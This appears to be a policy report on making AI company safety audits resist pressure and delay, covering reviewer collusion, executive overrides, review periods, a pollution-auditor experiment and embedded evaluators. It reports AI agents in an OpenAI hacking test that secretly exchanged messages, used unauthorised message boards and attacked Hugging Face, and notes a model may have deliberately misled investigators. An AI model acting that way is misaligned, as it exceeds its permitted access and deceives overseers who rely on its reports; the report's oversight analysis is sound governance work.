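|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 30% |
| Two careful, independent reviewers | 9% |
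| Two, but they collude over one bad change in ten | 18% |
| Two, but the second signs unread half the time | 19.5% |
| Two, with the same blind spot for a fifth of bad changes | 21% |
| Two, who each relax and catch only half | 25% |

The 70 per cent figure is invented, and a company should measure its own. The audit team can plant faulty changes in a copy of the scoring code and count how many each reviewer catches, as it can with altered transcripts. Timestamps are an easier check, since nobody can read 400 lines of code in twenty seconds. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict until the second has recorded her own also helps, as in a blind rerun.

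### Accomplices and small teams

Separation of duties fails if the second person wants the same dishonest result, which may happen when both people hold shares in the company. The collusion row in the table is for reviewers who deliberately approve one bad change in ten and review the rest honestly. This doubles the proportion of bad changes they let through, from 9 to about 18 per cent.

The company can make collusion harder by not letting people choose their own reviewer. Suppose that 12 people are qualified to approve a change, and three of them would help to cheat. An engineer who can choose will pick one of the three. If the system picks at random, he has a 25 per cent chance of getting one of them. If it picks two reviewers and requires both to approve, the chance that both are accomplices is

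(3 ÷ 12) × (2 ÷ 11) ≈ 0.045

or less than 5 per cent. The system must also stop him from withdrawing the change and submitting it again until he gets the reviewers he wants.

Choosing reviewers at random works badly in a small team. If only four people are qualified and three of them would cheat, there is a 75 per cent chance that a single reviewer would cheat and a 50 per cent chance that two reviewers both would. Biology tests may well have this problem, because few people understand both the laboratory work and how to get the most out of a model.

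One remedy is to give the scarce experts less to do. General auditors can check that the tested copy matches the released one, that the report includes every run, and that nobody changed the threshold. These checks require care but no knowledge of biology. The specialists then only need to regrade a sample of the most borderline answers. The company can also bring in an outside biologist, even one who has never worked with language models. OpenAI allows but does not require its advisory group to seek independent opinions on the evidence, and notes that these experts need not know much about AI.

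The company could also rotate reviewers between projects, so that the same two people don't approve each other's work for years. A newcomer will miss faults that an experienced reviewer would see, so the company could keep one experienced reviewer on each test and rotate the other.

### When an executive overrules the reviewers

None of these measures stops a senior person who has the authority to override them. OpenAI's leadership can launch a model against the advice of its Safety Advisory Group or without asking for it. There are reasonable arguments for allowing this. If a release had to wait for the committee's advice, the committee could block it by never finishing its work, which would give it a veto nobody intended. The public can also hold one named executive responsible more easily than a committee. These arguments are weaker when the executive also appoints the committee and controls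 its resources, as at OpenAI.

A company can keep a single decision-maker and still make stopping a launch easier than starting one. OpenAI already does something similar in training. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Letting the research team help judge the alarm weakens this safeguard, because a pause would stop that team's own work. Requiring the safety team to agree before work continues would fix that.

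Under the same principle, the head of testing, the advisory committee and the chief executive could each hold back a model's release alone. To launch over an objection, the chief executive would need to give written reasons and get the agreement of someone outside his or her chain of command, such as a board committee. Overriding the objection would not change the test score.

Sharing safety findings within the company makes it riskier for an executive to secretly ignore a clear warning, because many colleagues are likely to know about it. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and OpenAI lets any employee ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. But these employees see only finished findings. If graders had already been pressured into lowering the score below the threshold,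 employees would read that the model had passed.

Executives should not be able to change audit evidence before it reaches the report. A chief executive may need the power to launch a model, but doesn't need an account that can edit the model's grades, choose its graders or delete its logs. Without those permissions, an executive who wanted a different score would have to ask someone else to change it, and that person could refuse or keep a record of the request.

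## Giving internal auditors the power to resist delay and pressure

An executive who can't change a model's grades can still delay the audit. This doesn't require falsifying anything, so an auditor who looks only for falsified evidence will miss it. Managers can *postpone* an audit until its result no longer matters, for example because the model is already on sale. They can also *squeeze* it by letting it start so close to a launch that the auditors can't finish properly.

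Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of a model, audits of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) and audits of governance, which cover who approves a release and who can override a control. An audit of a model can delay its release, so managers in a hurry have the most reason to pressure the auditors doing it. A governance audit costs less, disrupts development less and has findings that stay valid longer. But no launch depends on it, so it has no firm deadline and managers can postpone it more easily.

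Postponing an audit often looks like ordinary planning. The head of audit normally proposes a plan for the next 12 months, and the board approves it. Companies typically audit low-risk areas only every two to three years, so a manager who gets release approvals classed as low-risk can put off their audit without having to request a delay. At the current pace of releases, roughly seven to ten models could come out before the next audit.

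Audit plans have to change as risks change. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global association, requires a new risk assessment at least once a year and recommends a review every quarter. Gomez and colleagues give an example of how fast risks can change. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model, and by November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. The board should therefore allow changes to the plan but approve each deferral itself. If the plan keeps showing the original date, the reason for the delay and who asked for it, directors will notice when the same audit is repeatedly postponed.

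### Launch pace at OpenAI

A release schedule can leave too little time for reviews even when nobody intends to obstruct them. David Robinson, who wrote OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned after three and a half years at the company. He wrote in an essay explaining his decision that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He argued that this approach makes failures inevitable and that the stakes rise as the technology improves.

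*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Robinson describing his colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures may well reduce the risk, but they don't address Robinson's complaint that launches follow one another too quickly.

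OpenAI's actions that week are a better defence than its statement. It shelved the launch of its Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests, and The News International reported that it had also stopped training its most advanced models. A bad test result could evidently still stop a launch. This doesn't show whether reviewers had enough time with the models that passed, which is where time pressure would do harm. Robinson's account is one person's judgement about care, not a record of how many days the testers had.

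Robinson also argued that regulations and new laws are not enough, because the problem is the culture. This is a serious objection to the controls below, since a company in a hurry could obey a rule on review time and still do the review badly. But the rule would at least require managers to persuade someone else before shortening a review. Without it, a tester who wants another week must persuade managers to move the launch.

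### Deadlines for answering auditors

Staff can delay an audit for weeks without ever refusing a request. Suppose that the hypothetical company has 25 working days until its launch. The auditor needs ten days for her own work and has to make ten requests for records, each of which depends on the answer to the one before. If *w* is the time for her own work, *n* the number of requests and *r* the time staff take to answer each one, the audit takes

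*w* + *n* × *r*

working days. If staff answer in one day, she finishes in 20 days, with a week to spare. If they take three days, she needs 40, and finishes three weeks after the launch. No single answer was slow enough to justify a complaint.

A two-day deadline for each request would not solve this, because the audit would still take 30 days. The auditor also has to reduce the number of requests that depend on one another. The test plan shows which records to expect, so she can ask for all the standard ones at the start. With one large request and four follow-ups, each answered in two days, she would finish in 20 days.

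When staff miss the deadline for answering an auditor's request, software should escalate the request automatically. It could alert the person's manager after two days, the chief executive after four and a board committee after six. If the auditor had to decide each time whether to complain, she would use up goodwill, and a manager could ask her to wait as a favour. With automatic escalation, she could grant that favour only by stopping the alert, which the log would record.

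Only the auditor should be able to mark a request as answered, because otherwise staff could meet the deadline with an empty folder. But Gomez and colleagues warn that the interviews, walkthroughs and document requests in frequent audits take time away from safety and engineering work. Staff who think a request is too broad should therefore be able to appeal to someone outside their team and the audit team, who rules within a day. The launch stays on hold in the meantime, so a team gains nothing by disputing every request.

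### A minimum review period

Cutting the time for an audit reduces the chance of finding a problem, however hard the auditors work. In the earlier example, staff had altered ten of 1,000 transcripts, and an auditor needed 15 minutes to read each one. If the report reaches her on a Thursday morning and the launch is on Monday, she has two eight-hour days and can read 64 transcripts. A random sample of 64 has about a 49 per cent chance of including an altered one. With eight working days, the chance would be about 95 per cent. Four auditors could read just as much by Friday evening, but adding auditors would not make it possible to finish a two-week rerun over a weekend.

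The review should be long enough for the slowest check the auditors might need. If a rerun takes ten working days, the auditors can read transcripts while it runs. With five more days to settle disagreements over the results, the minimum is 15 working days. The count should begin when the audit team confirms that it has the complete records and the final version of the model. If it began when the evaluation team sent its report, that team could shorten the review by sending the logs a week later. The count should start again if engineers change the model enough to require a new test.

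Under this rule, a late start to testing would delay the launch by the same amount, instead of cutting into the time for checks as late design work did at Daihatsu. The rule would also make it clear from the outset that some schedules are impossible. The review would take 15 of the hypothetical company's 25 days, leaving ten for the tests. If planning the tests takes five days and running them takes ten, the company was already five days short when it announced the date.

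Fifteen working days is almost a fifth of the average time between major releases, so the rule is a real burden. It is also too long for a small update. A company could set a shorter period for updates if it defines in writing what counts as an update and someone other than the product manager decides which models qualify. Fifteen days may be too few for an unfamiliar kind of model, and managers tend to treat a minimum as the normal length. The head of audit should therefore be able to extend the review once, by up to five days, without anyone's permission.

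### What happens if the review isn't finished

A team that suspects its model will fail a review benefits from delay if the company lets the launch go ahead on the planned date with the review unfinished. If the company instead blocks the launch until the review is finished, each day of delay costs the team a day of sales, which gives it a reason to find any missing logs quickly.

Reviewers who can block a launch could delay it by working slowly. OpenAI avoids this by letting its leaders decide without them, but a narrower fix is to give the reviewers a deadline too. The clock would stop only while they wait for records from the audited team, so the team couldn't run it out by withholding them. If the reviewers still ran late, the launch would stay blocked while a board committee reviewed a list of the remaining work and decided whether to give them more time or release the model.

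Blocking a launch also puts more pressure on the auditors. Managers who can't launch until the review is complete may press the head of audit to call it complete, perhaps without the rerun. The audit plan should list the steps the auditors must finish. Dropping a step should require the committee's agreement, and the final report should list any dropped step on its first page.

The company may also start using the model internally while it waits. Gomez and colleagues point out that current external checks largely don't cover the risks from using unreleased models inside a company. If thousands of employees and automated systems already depend on a model, managers will have a harder time withdrawing it, whatever the review finds. The block should therefore cover wide internal use as well as release. An exception makes sense for urgent repairs, such as closing a security hole in a model that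 customers already use, but the company should set a date for the review before it makes the repair.

### Findings that nobody fixes

Managers who can't delay a review can still delay the fixes it calls for. To prevent this, the company needs a register that lists each finding's owner, its due date and the evidence that will show the problem is fixed. The audit team should check that evidence and close the finding itself. If owners could close their own findings, they might do so with only an email promising a fix.

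Summary figures can hide a growing problem. If each release produces 12 findings and the company fixes nine before the next release, managers can truthfully report a 75 per cent repair rate each time. But each release adds three findings to the backlog, which will reach 12 after four releases. The board should see the number of open findings and the age of the oldest serious one, as well as the repair rate.

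Staff can also clear an overdue finding from the list by lowering its severity, merging it with another or accepting the risk. Each can be reasonable. For instance, an old fault may no longer matter if the company has withdrawn the model. The register should keep the finding's original wording and date, and a named executive should sign any decision to accept a serious risk. Any request for a second extension should go to the board committee. A serious finding that is still overdue when the next model is ready should block that release too, because otherwise the condition attached to the previous approval would have no force.

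Some fixes work for a month and then fail. Gomez and colleagues suggest that after a safety incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities, a company could audit an area every quarter or every six months to confirm that the fixes still work. They would reserve this for the highest-risk areas, because formal audits often take several weeks and a busy safety team can't accommodate many.

### Appointing and paying the head of audit

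All these rules work only if the head of audit is willing to enforce them against senior colleagues. At HealthSouth, the chief financial officer could cut off the chief auditing officer's access to the ledgers. Gomez and colleagues recommend that the audit team report directly to the board, that it be separate from both the product and safety teams, and that its pay not depend on developing or launching models. The reporting line alone would not be enough, because executives could still influence the audit through the decisions in this table.

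| Decision | How executives could use it | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Choose someone unlikely to object | A board committee chooses, after hearing the executives' views |
| Pay | Make a bad finding expensive for the auditor | The committee sets the pay, with no bonus for launches |
| Budget | Leave too few people or too little computing power for a rerun | The committee approves the budget, and only it can make cuts |
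| Access | Refuse records or put off granting permission | The audit charter grants access in advance, and refusals go to the committee |
| Removal | Dismiss or transfer the auditor before a critical report | The committee votes, after hearing the auditor without executives present |

Setting an auditor's pay is difficult at an AI company because many employees expect shares. A head of audit who owns many shares would lose money by delaying a launch, as the evaluation engineer would in the earlier example. A higher cash salary avoids this but costs the company more up front. If the company does grant shares, it could require the auditor to sell them on a fixed schedule, so she can't time a sale around a report. A bonus for each problem she finds would instead encourage her to report trivial ones.

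The committee should also check what resources the auditors actually receive, because they may not get all they were promised. In mid-2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power to its superalignment team, which studied how to keep very capable AI under control. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker profile, puts the team's actual share at around 1 to 2 per cent. An audit team would be just as vulnerable, and without enough computing power it could not rerun a test that a manager wanted it to leave alone.

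An executive who wants to remove an auditor less visibly than by dismissing her can promote her to another job, merge her team with the compliance department or hire a new superior for her. The committee should have to approve any of these moves. A fixed term of, say, five years would also keep her from depending on someone's goodwill for renewal each year, as members of OpenAI's advisory group do. A fixed term would make an incompetent auditor harder to replace, so the committee should be able to dismiss her for poor work if it gives written reasons.

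She also needs to speak to directors without executives in the room. Every regular committee meeting should include a private session with her, because if she has to request one, it will look like an accusation and she may put it off. The directors should ask each time whether anyone has pressed her to delay, soften or drop a finding, and what she would have checked with two more weeks. They should also read some of her draft findings, because a problem described as serious in the draft may have become minor in the final report.

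### Finding auditors with the right skills

A head of audit with strong legal protections can still lose an argument about how a model works. If the head of research tells her that a rerun is technically pointless, she needs someone who can judge whether that is true. Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the audit team.

An *in-house* team knows the company's systems and can follow repairs over several years. It also works inside the company's existing security, so sensitive files don't have to leave. AI developers already employ people with the technical knowledge, though these people may need to learn how to audit. But outsiders may doubt that a company can audit itself impartially. The company can instead *outsource* most or all of the work to a firm that can start quickly and knows how to run an audit. However, the firm may understand less about AI, and the company has to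 share more sensitive information with outsiders. The firm may also sell consultancy to the company, which would give it a reason to please the managers.

Gomez and colleagues think *co-sourcing* offers the best balance. The company keeps its own head of audit, who plans the work and reports to the board, and brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. The most sensitive files can stay with the internal staff. Co-sourcing requires clear contracts, because otherwise each side might assume that the other is following up a finding. The outsiders' conclusions are also weaker evidence if they can't see the files. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence behind them.

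Co-sourcing can help prevent stalling. If the company has signed contracts with specialists and cleared them for access before testing begins, managers can't use the search for an expert as a reason to wait. The company can also change how much of the audit work it outsources as it grows. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit team in 2018, moved to co-sourcing and had a largely in-house team by 2024.

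A new audit team can start with easier work, such as checking access rights, logs and approvals. Auditors from banking or information security already know how to do this, and Gomez and colleagues expect those skills to transfer well. The team could find out within weeks whether reviewers had enough time before the last three launches, but it would need specialists to judge whether the reviewers' tests were any good.

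### When directors depend on the chief executive

A direct line to the board protects an auditor only if the directors will act on what she tells them. Gomez and colleagues note Schuett's concern about keeping audit independent in fast-moving, founder-run companies. A founder who controls the shareholders' votes may be able to replace the directors, and a chief executive without that power may still have recommended most of them.

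The effect can be large. Suppose that an auditor asks a committee of three directors to delay a launch, and that her case is good. An independent director backs her 90 per cent of the time, and a director who depends on the chief executive backs her 20 per cent of the time. With no independent directors, the chance that at least two of the three support her is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 0.10

or about 10 per cent. The table compares this with a rule that lets any one director delay the launch.

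| Independent directors, out of three | Chance that a majority backs the auditor | Chance that at least one director backs her |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 49% |
| One | 33% | 94% |
| Two | 85% | 99% |
| Three | 97% | 99.9% |

If a three-member board committee decides by majority vote, two members can outvote a single independent director. A company that can't quickly change its board could instead let any committee member hold a launch for a few days, until the full board meets and votes in writing. Even one independent director would then make a great difference. A director could misuse this power, but a short delay does limited harm.

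These figures assume that directors decide independently. Directors who owe their seats to the same person will probably vote the same way, so the 49 per cent figure for a committee with no independent members is too high. If the three always voted together, the figure would be 20 per cent.

OpenAI's recent history shows why the composition of a board matters. According to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker profile, allies of the chief executive, Sam Altman, have filled the board that had the power to dismiss him. "Allies" is a journalist's description, and a director who admires Altman might still vote to delay a dangerous model. An independent investigation into the allegations behind the attempt to remove him did not produce a written report, so later directors and regulators can't easily check whether the investigators were thorough.

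Warning directors can help even when they depend on the chief executive. If the auditor warns them in writing and the minutes record that they received the warning, they can't plausibly claim later that they knew nothing. This gives even a reluctant director a reason to ask questions. The audit team should keep its own copy of the warning, and the charter should require a written answer.

Changing who selects the directors would do more. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already elects some of the company's board. Seats that the chief executive can't fill are especially valuable on the committee that oversees the head of audit, where two independent members out of three could decide most votes.

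### The White House accord and the European code

The White House accord commits its six signatories to "empower an internal team" to check their controls and to have a board committee oversee the work (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan lists five commitments.

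| Date | What each company committed to do | What the commitment leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Who appoints its head, and how much power it has |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How long the timeline can be |
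| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How strict the minimum must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What happens if it doesn't meet |

The word "aim" comes from the White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Even if the committee meets on time, it may have little to discuss. An auditor hired on 31 December who did a rapid six-to-eight-week review would finish between 11 and 25 February. By 31 January the directors could confirm that the company had formed a team and written its standards, but they would probably not know whether the controls worked. A second meeting in March would be more useful, but the published dates don't include one.

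All of this is voluntary. Mascellino reports that Trump told reporters AI companies should police themselves, though the accord acknowledges that the government might later turn the measures into law. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

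Both criticisms apply to stalling. A company could form its team by the deadline, give it three people and no power to hold a launch, and still keep its promise. But public dates make at least one kind of delay visible. If a company has no team on 1 January, journalists and directors can ask why, whereas few outsiders would notice if it postponed an audit it had never announced.

The European Union's code of practice is more specific about what internal overseers should examine. According to Gomez and colleagues, its eighth commitment requires a company to decide and document who is responsible for assessing how it identifies, prioritises, reduces, monitors and controls the most serious risks. A signatory therefore falls short if it reports only a model's test scores to its board, because its risk management must also be assessed.

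The code lets companies choose the form of this assessment, so a board that wants it to withstand pressure should put the response deadlines, the minimum review period and the dismissal rules into the audit charter. Only the board should be able to change them, so that an executive facing a late launch can't suspend the rules for that one model.

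## Using outside auditors without letting the company steer them

Unlike even a well-protected head of audit, an outside auditor doesn't work for the company. But the company usually chooses the auditor, pays them and decides which records to hand over. An auditor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody at the company asks for it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in India.

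### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly emissions audit by a private firm, which they hired and paid themselves. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, while taking all the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

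The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
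- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. The legal limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the limit, and 73 per cent as between 75 and 100 per cent of it. The colleges found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent over the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

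Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. The plants also responded by cutting pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

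Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors still put 39 per cent of particulate readings in the narrow band below the limit, while the colleges found only 14 per cent there.

Duflo and colleagues made all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, though other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They expect the changes to depend on one another. Repeat checks give an auditor little reason to be honest if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

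### What an AI audit could copy

Paying auditors from a central pool would be the easiest part to copy. Each AI developer could pay into a fund in proportion to its revenue, and the fund would pay auditors enough to cover a thorough test. The fund would also have to bar auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audit.

Repeat checks should work even better for AI. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so an honest reading can differ from one taken ten days later. A saved copy of a model doesn't change, so a second auditor can test exactly the same thing. But AI auditors would need more frequent checks, because each one does fewer audits. A team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified all 15 reports, and each had an independent 20 per cent chance of a repeat check, the chance that at least one would get a check was

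1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.96

or 96 per cent. For an AI auditor who does three audits a year, the chance would be 1 − 0.8³, or only about 49 per cent. To raise it to 96 per cent, the fund would have to repeat about two audits in three.

Random assignment is the hardest part. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and they all measured the same pollutants. AI has far fewer qualified auditors, and they have different specialities, so a random draw might assign an expert on the inner workings of models to check how a company grades biology answers. A fund could instead draw from a shortlist of auditors qualified for the job, or choose the auditor itself. Either would stop a company from picking a lenient auditor.

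Two other conditions in Gujarat would be harder to reproduce. The auditors measured pollution by a standard method against a fixed limit, whereas AI testers have no settled rules on how much effort to put into a test or how to score it. The regulator also punished offenders. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to about one in ten of the plants, so owners had reason to care about an accurate report. If nobody with power over an AI company acts on an accurate report, the company may ignore it.

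The Gujarat readings clustered just below the limit, and AI test results could be checked for the same pattern. A single AI company produces too few results to show one, but an organisation that collected results from every developer could see whether they bunched just below the capability thresholds. Bunching can have an innocent cause, since factory owners might clean up just enough to comply, and AI developers might restrict a model's abilities for the same reason. Repeat checks ruled this out in Gujarat, and an AI auditor would have to rerun some of the tests to rule it out too.

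### Six days inside OpenAI

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 led to the closest thing yet to a full outside investigation of a safety incident at an AI company. During a hacking test at OpenAI, hundreds of AI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages and joined in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises. They published their report on 26 August.

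#### Who set the scope

On 29 July, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair because a large share of the tasks turned out to be impossible, but the answer could also shift some blame away from OpenAI.

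OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. These dates excluded the later part of a break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May. The investigators had some evidence for the end date, because Hugging Face's account and the transcripts both indicated that the agents lost access then, but they had no mandate to check OpenAI's reason for the start date.

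The two sides left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for repairs. These limits made sense for a short study of how the agents behaved. But the investigators could not examine whether an employee had ignored a warning or weakened a control, so the lack of such findings is not evidence that staff acted properly.

#### What the investigators saw

The auditors had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not fetch it from its systems themselves. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, it supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

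To check this second set, the investigators picked 100 random messages from a copy of the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. An auditor can do this check without access to the underlying systems, but here OpenAI supplied both sets of records, so they were not independent.

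They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the main model in the incident because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

The investigators had only six days to study more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and METR acknowledged that the model might also have misled them deliberately. Another developer's model could have reread a sample if OpenAI had been willing to run that model in a secure room.

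#### Money and speed

METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. That is as much as Brundage and colleagues expect an entire basic audit to cost. METR used this access for the investigation, so it was not much of an inducement, but it made the work dependent on OpenAI's goodwill. So did the limit on how much text the investigators could process, which OpenAI raised from 40 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute to 400 million by the last visit. A less helpful company could have left the limit unchanged, so the audit contract should fix both the limit and the computing budget in advance.

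#### Redactions and tone

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. The private version quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed only 30 such quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

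METR stated on the first page of its report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Every outside auditor should insist on the right to include such a statement, because it lets the company protect its secrets without hiding that it has cut something important.

A company's influence on tone is harder to see. After OpenAI commented on drafts, METR corrected errors and also changed some of the emphasis and tone. METR disclosed in a footnote that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents had affected its judgement calls on drafting and redactions. It stands by its substantive conclusions.

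This resembles the problem in Gujarat, although METR had no fee to lose. Any auditor who can get in only by invitation has to consider whether it will be invited back. METR's defence is that OpenAI was forthcoming, shared more data when asked and set a strong precedent by bringing in outsiders early. The two extra visits support that, but they also show how much the investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Under the original agreement, it would have ended after two days with a much poorer set of transcripts.

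### The embedded evaluators

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to internal systems and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who tested only the final version of a model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some dangers come from models that a company uses only internally, and others depend on its procedures, such as whether it monitors every place it uses a model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

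Apollo Research has a stake in this argument because it does such work. But METR's findings support the argument, because the main model in the incident was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent embedded evaluators with the same level of access as employees. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors, whose arrangements differ considerably: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of models) and Transluce (a nonprofit research lab).

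| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, saved copies, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | Anything learned from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof before publication |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
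| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including any that OpenAI's tests missed | Samples of saved copies, transcripts and monitoring records | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

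Apollo Research has the largest stated time commitment. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks. Under its agreement, METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run and change its methods as it learns more, so a team that had hidden a problem from OpenAI's standard tests could not be sure where METR would look.

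Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, and it plans to publish some of what it learns. But when the findings go mainly to the people who train the model, the work is closer to technical support than to an audit.

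#### Altman's pledge and the actual terms

Altman promised "employee-like access". Transluce has said publicly that its access does not reach that level. This is strong evidence that OpenAI has not yet kept the promise, because Transluce signed the agreement and has a clear interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further criticism from Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She said the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx argued that conversations with staff help outsiders find their blind spots.

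If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule may do more to hide gaming than any limit on technical access, because a tester who knows that someone dropped a run from a report can't tell the team where to look without OpenAI finding out.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees and ask OpenAI for formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

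Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deserves credit for voluntarily choosing credible partners, but he doesn't think the programme meets Altman's pledge. OpenAI says it has met its commitments under the White House accord, and it may have, but those commitments were weaker than what Altman had promised.

OpenAI has good security reasons for some of the limits. Even a trusted outsider rarely needs a copy of a model's weights, and Slack contains private and commercial messages that have nothing to do with safety. OpenAI could let assessors search the relevant channels and open messages if they give a reason. Security doesn't justify requiring OpenAI to be involved in a conversation between an assessor and a tester, since both have already agreed to protect its secrets.

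Anthropic made its pledge before OpenAI did, but less is publicly known about how Anthropic is carrying it out. NPR points to a recent METR report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its model development. The report worried some people in the field because it suggested that leading companies might be getting close to having AI build more powerful AI by itself. It is a good sign that outsiders could publish such an unsettling finding, but this doesn't show that they had the same access as an employee. An auditor should judge Anthropic's programme by its written terms, as with OpenAI's.

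#### The right to explain what is missing

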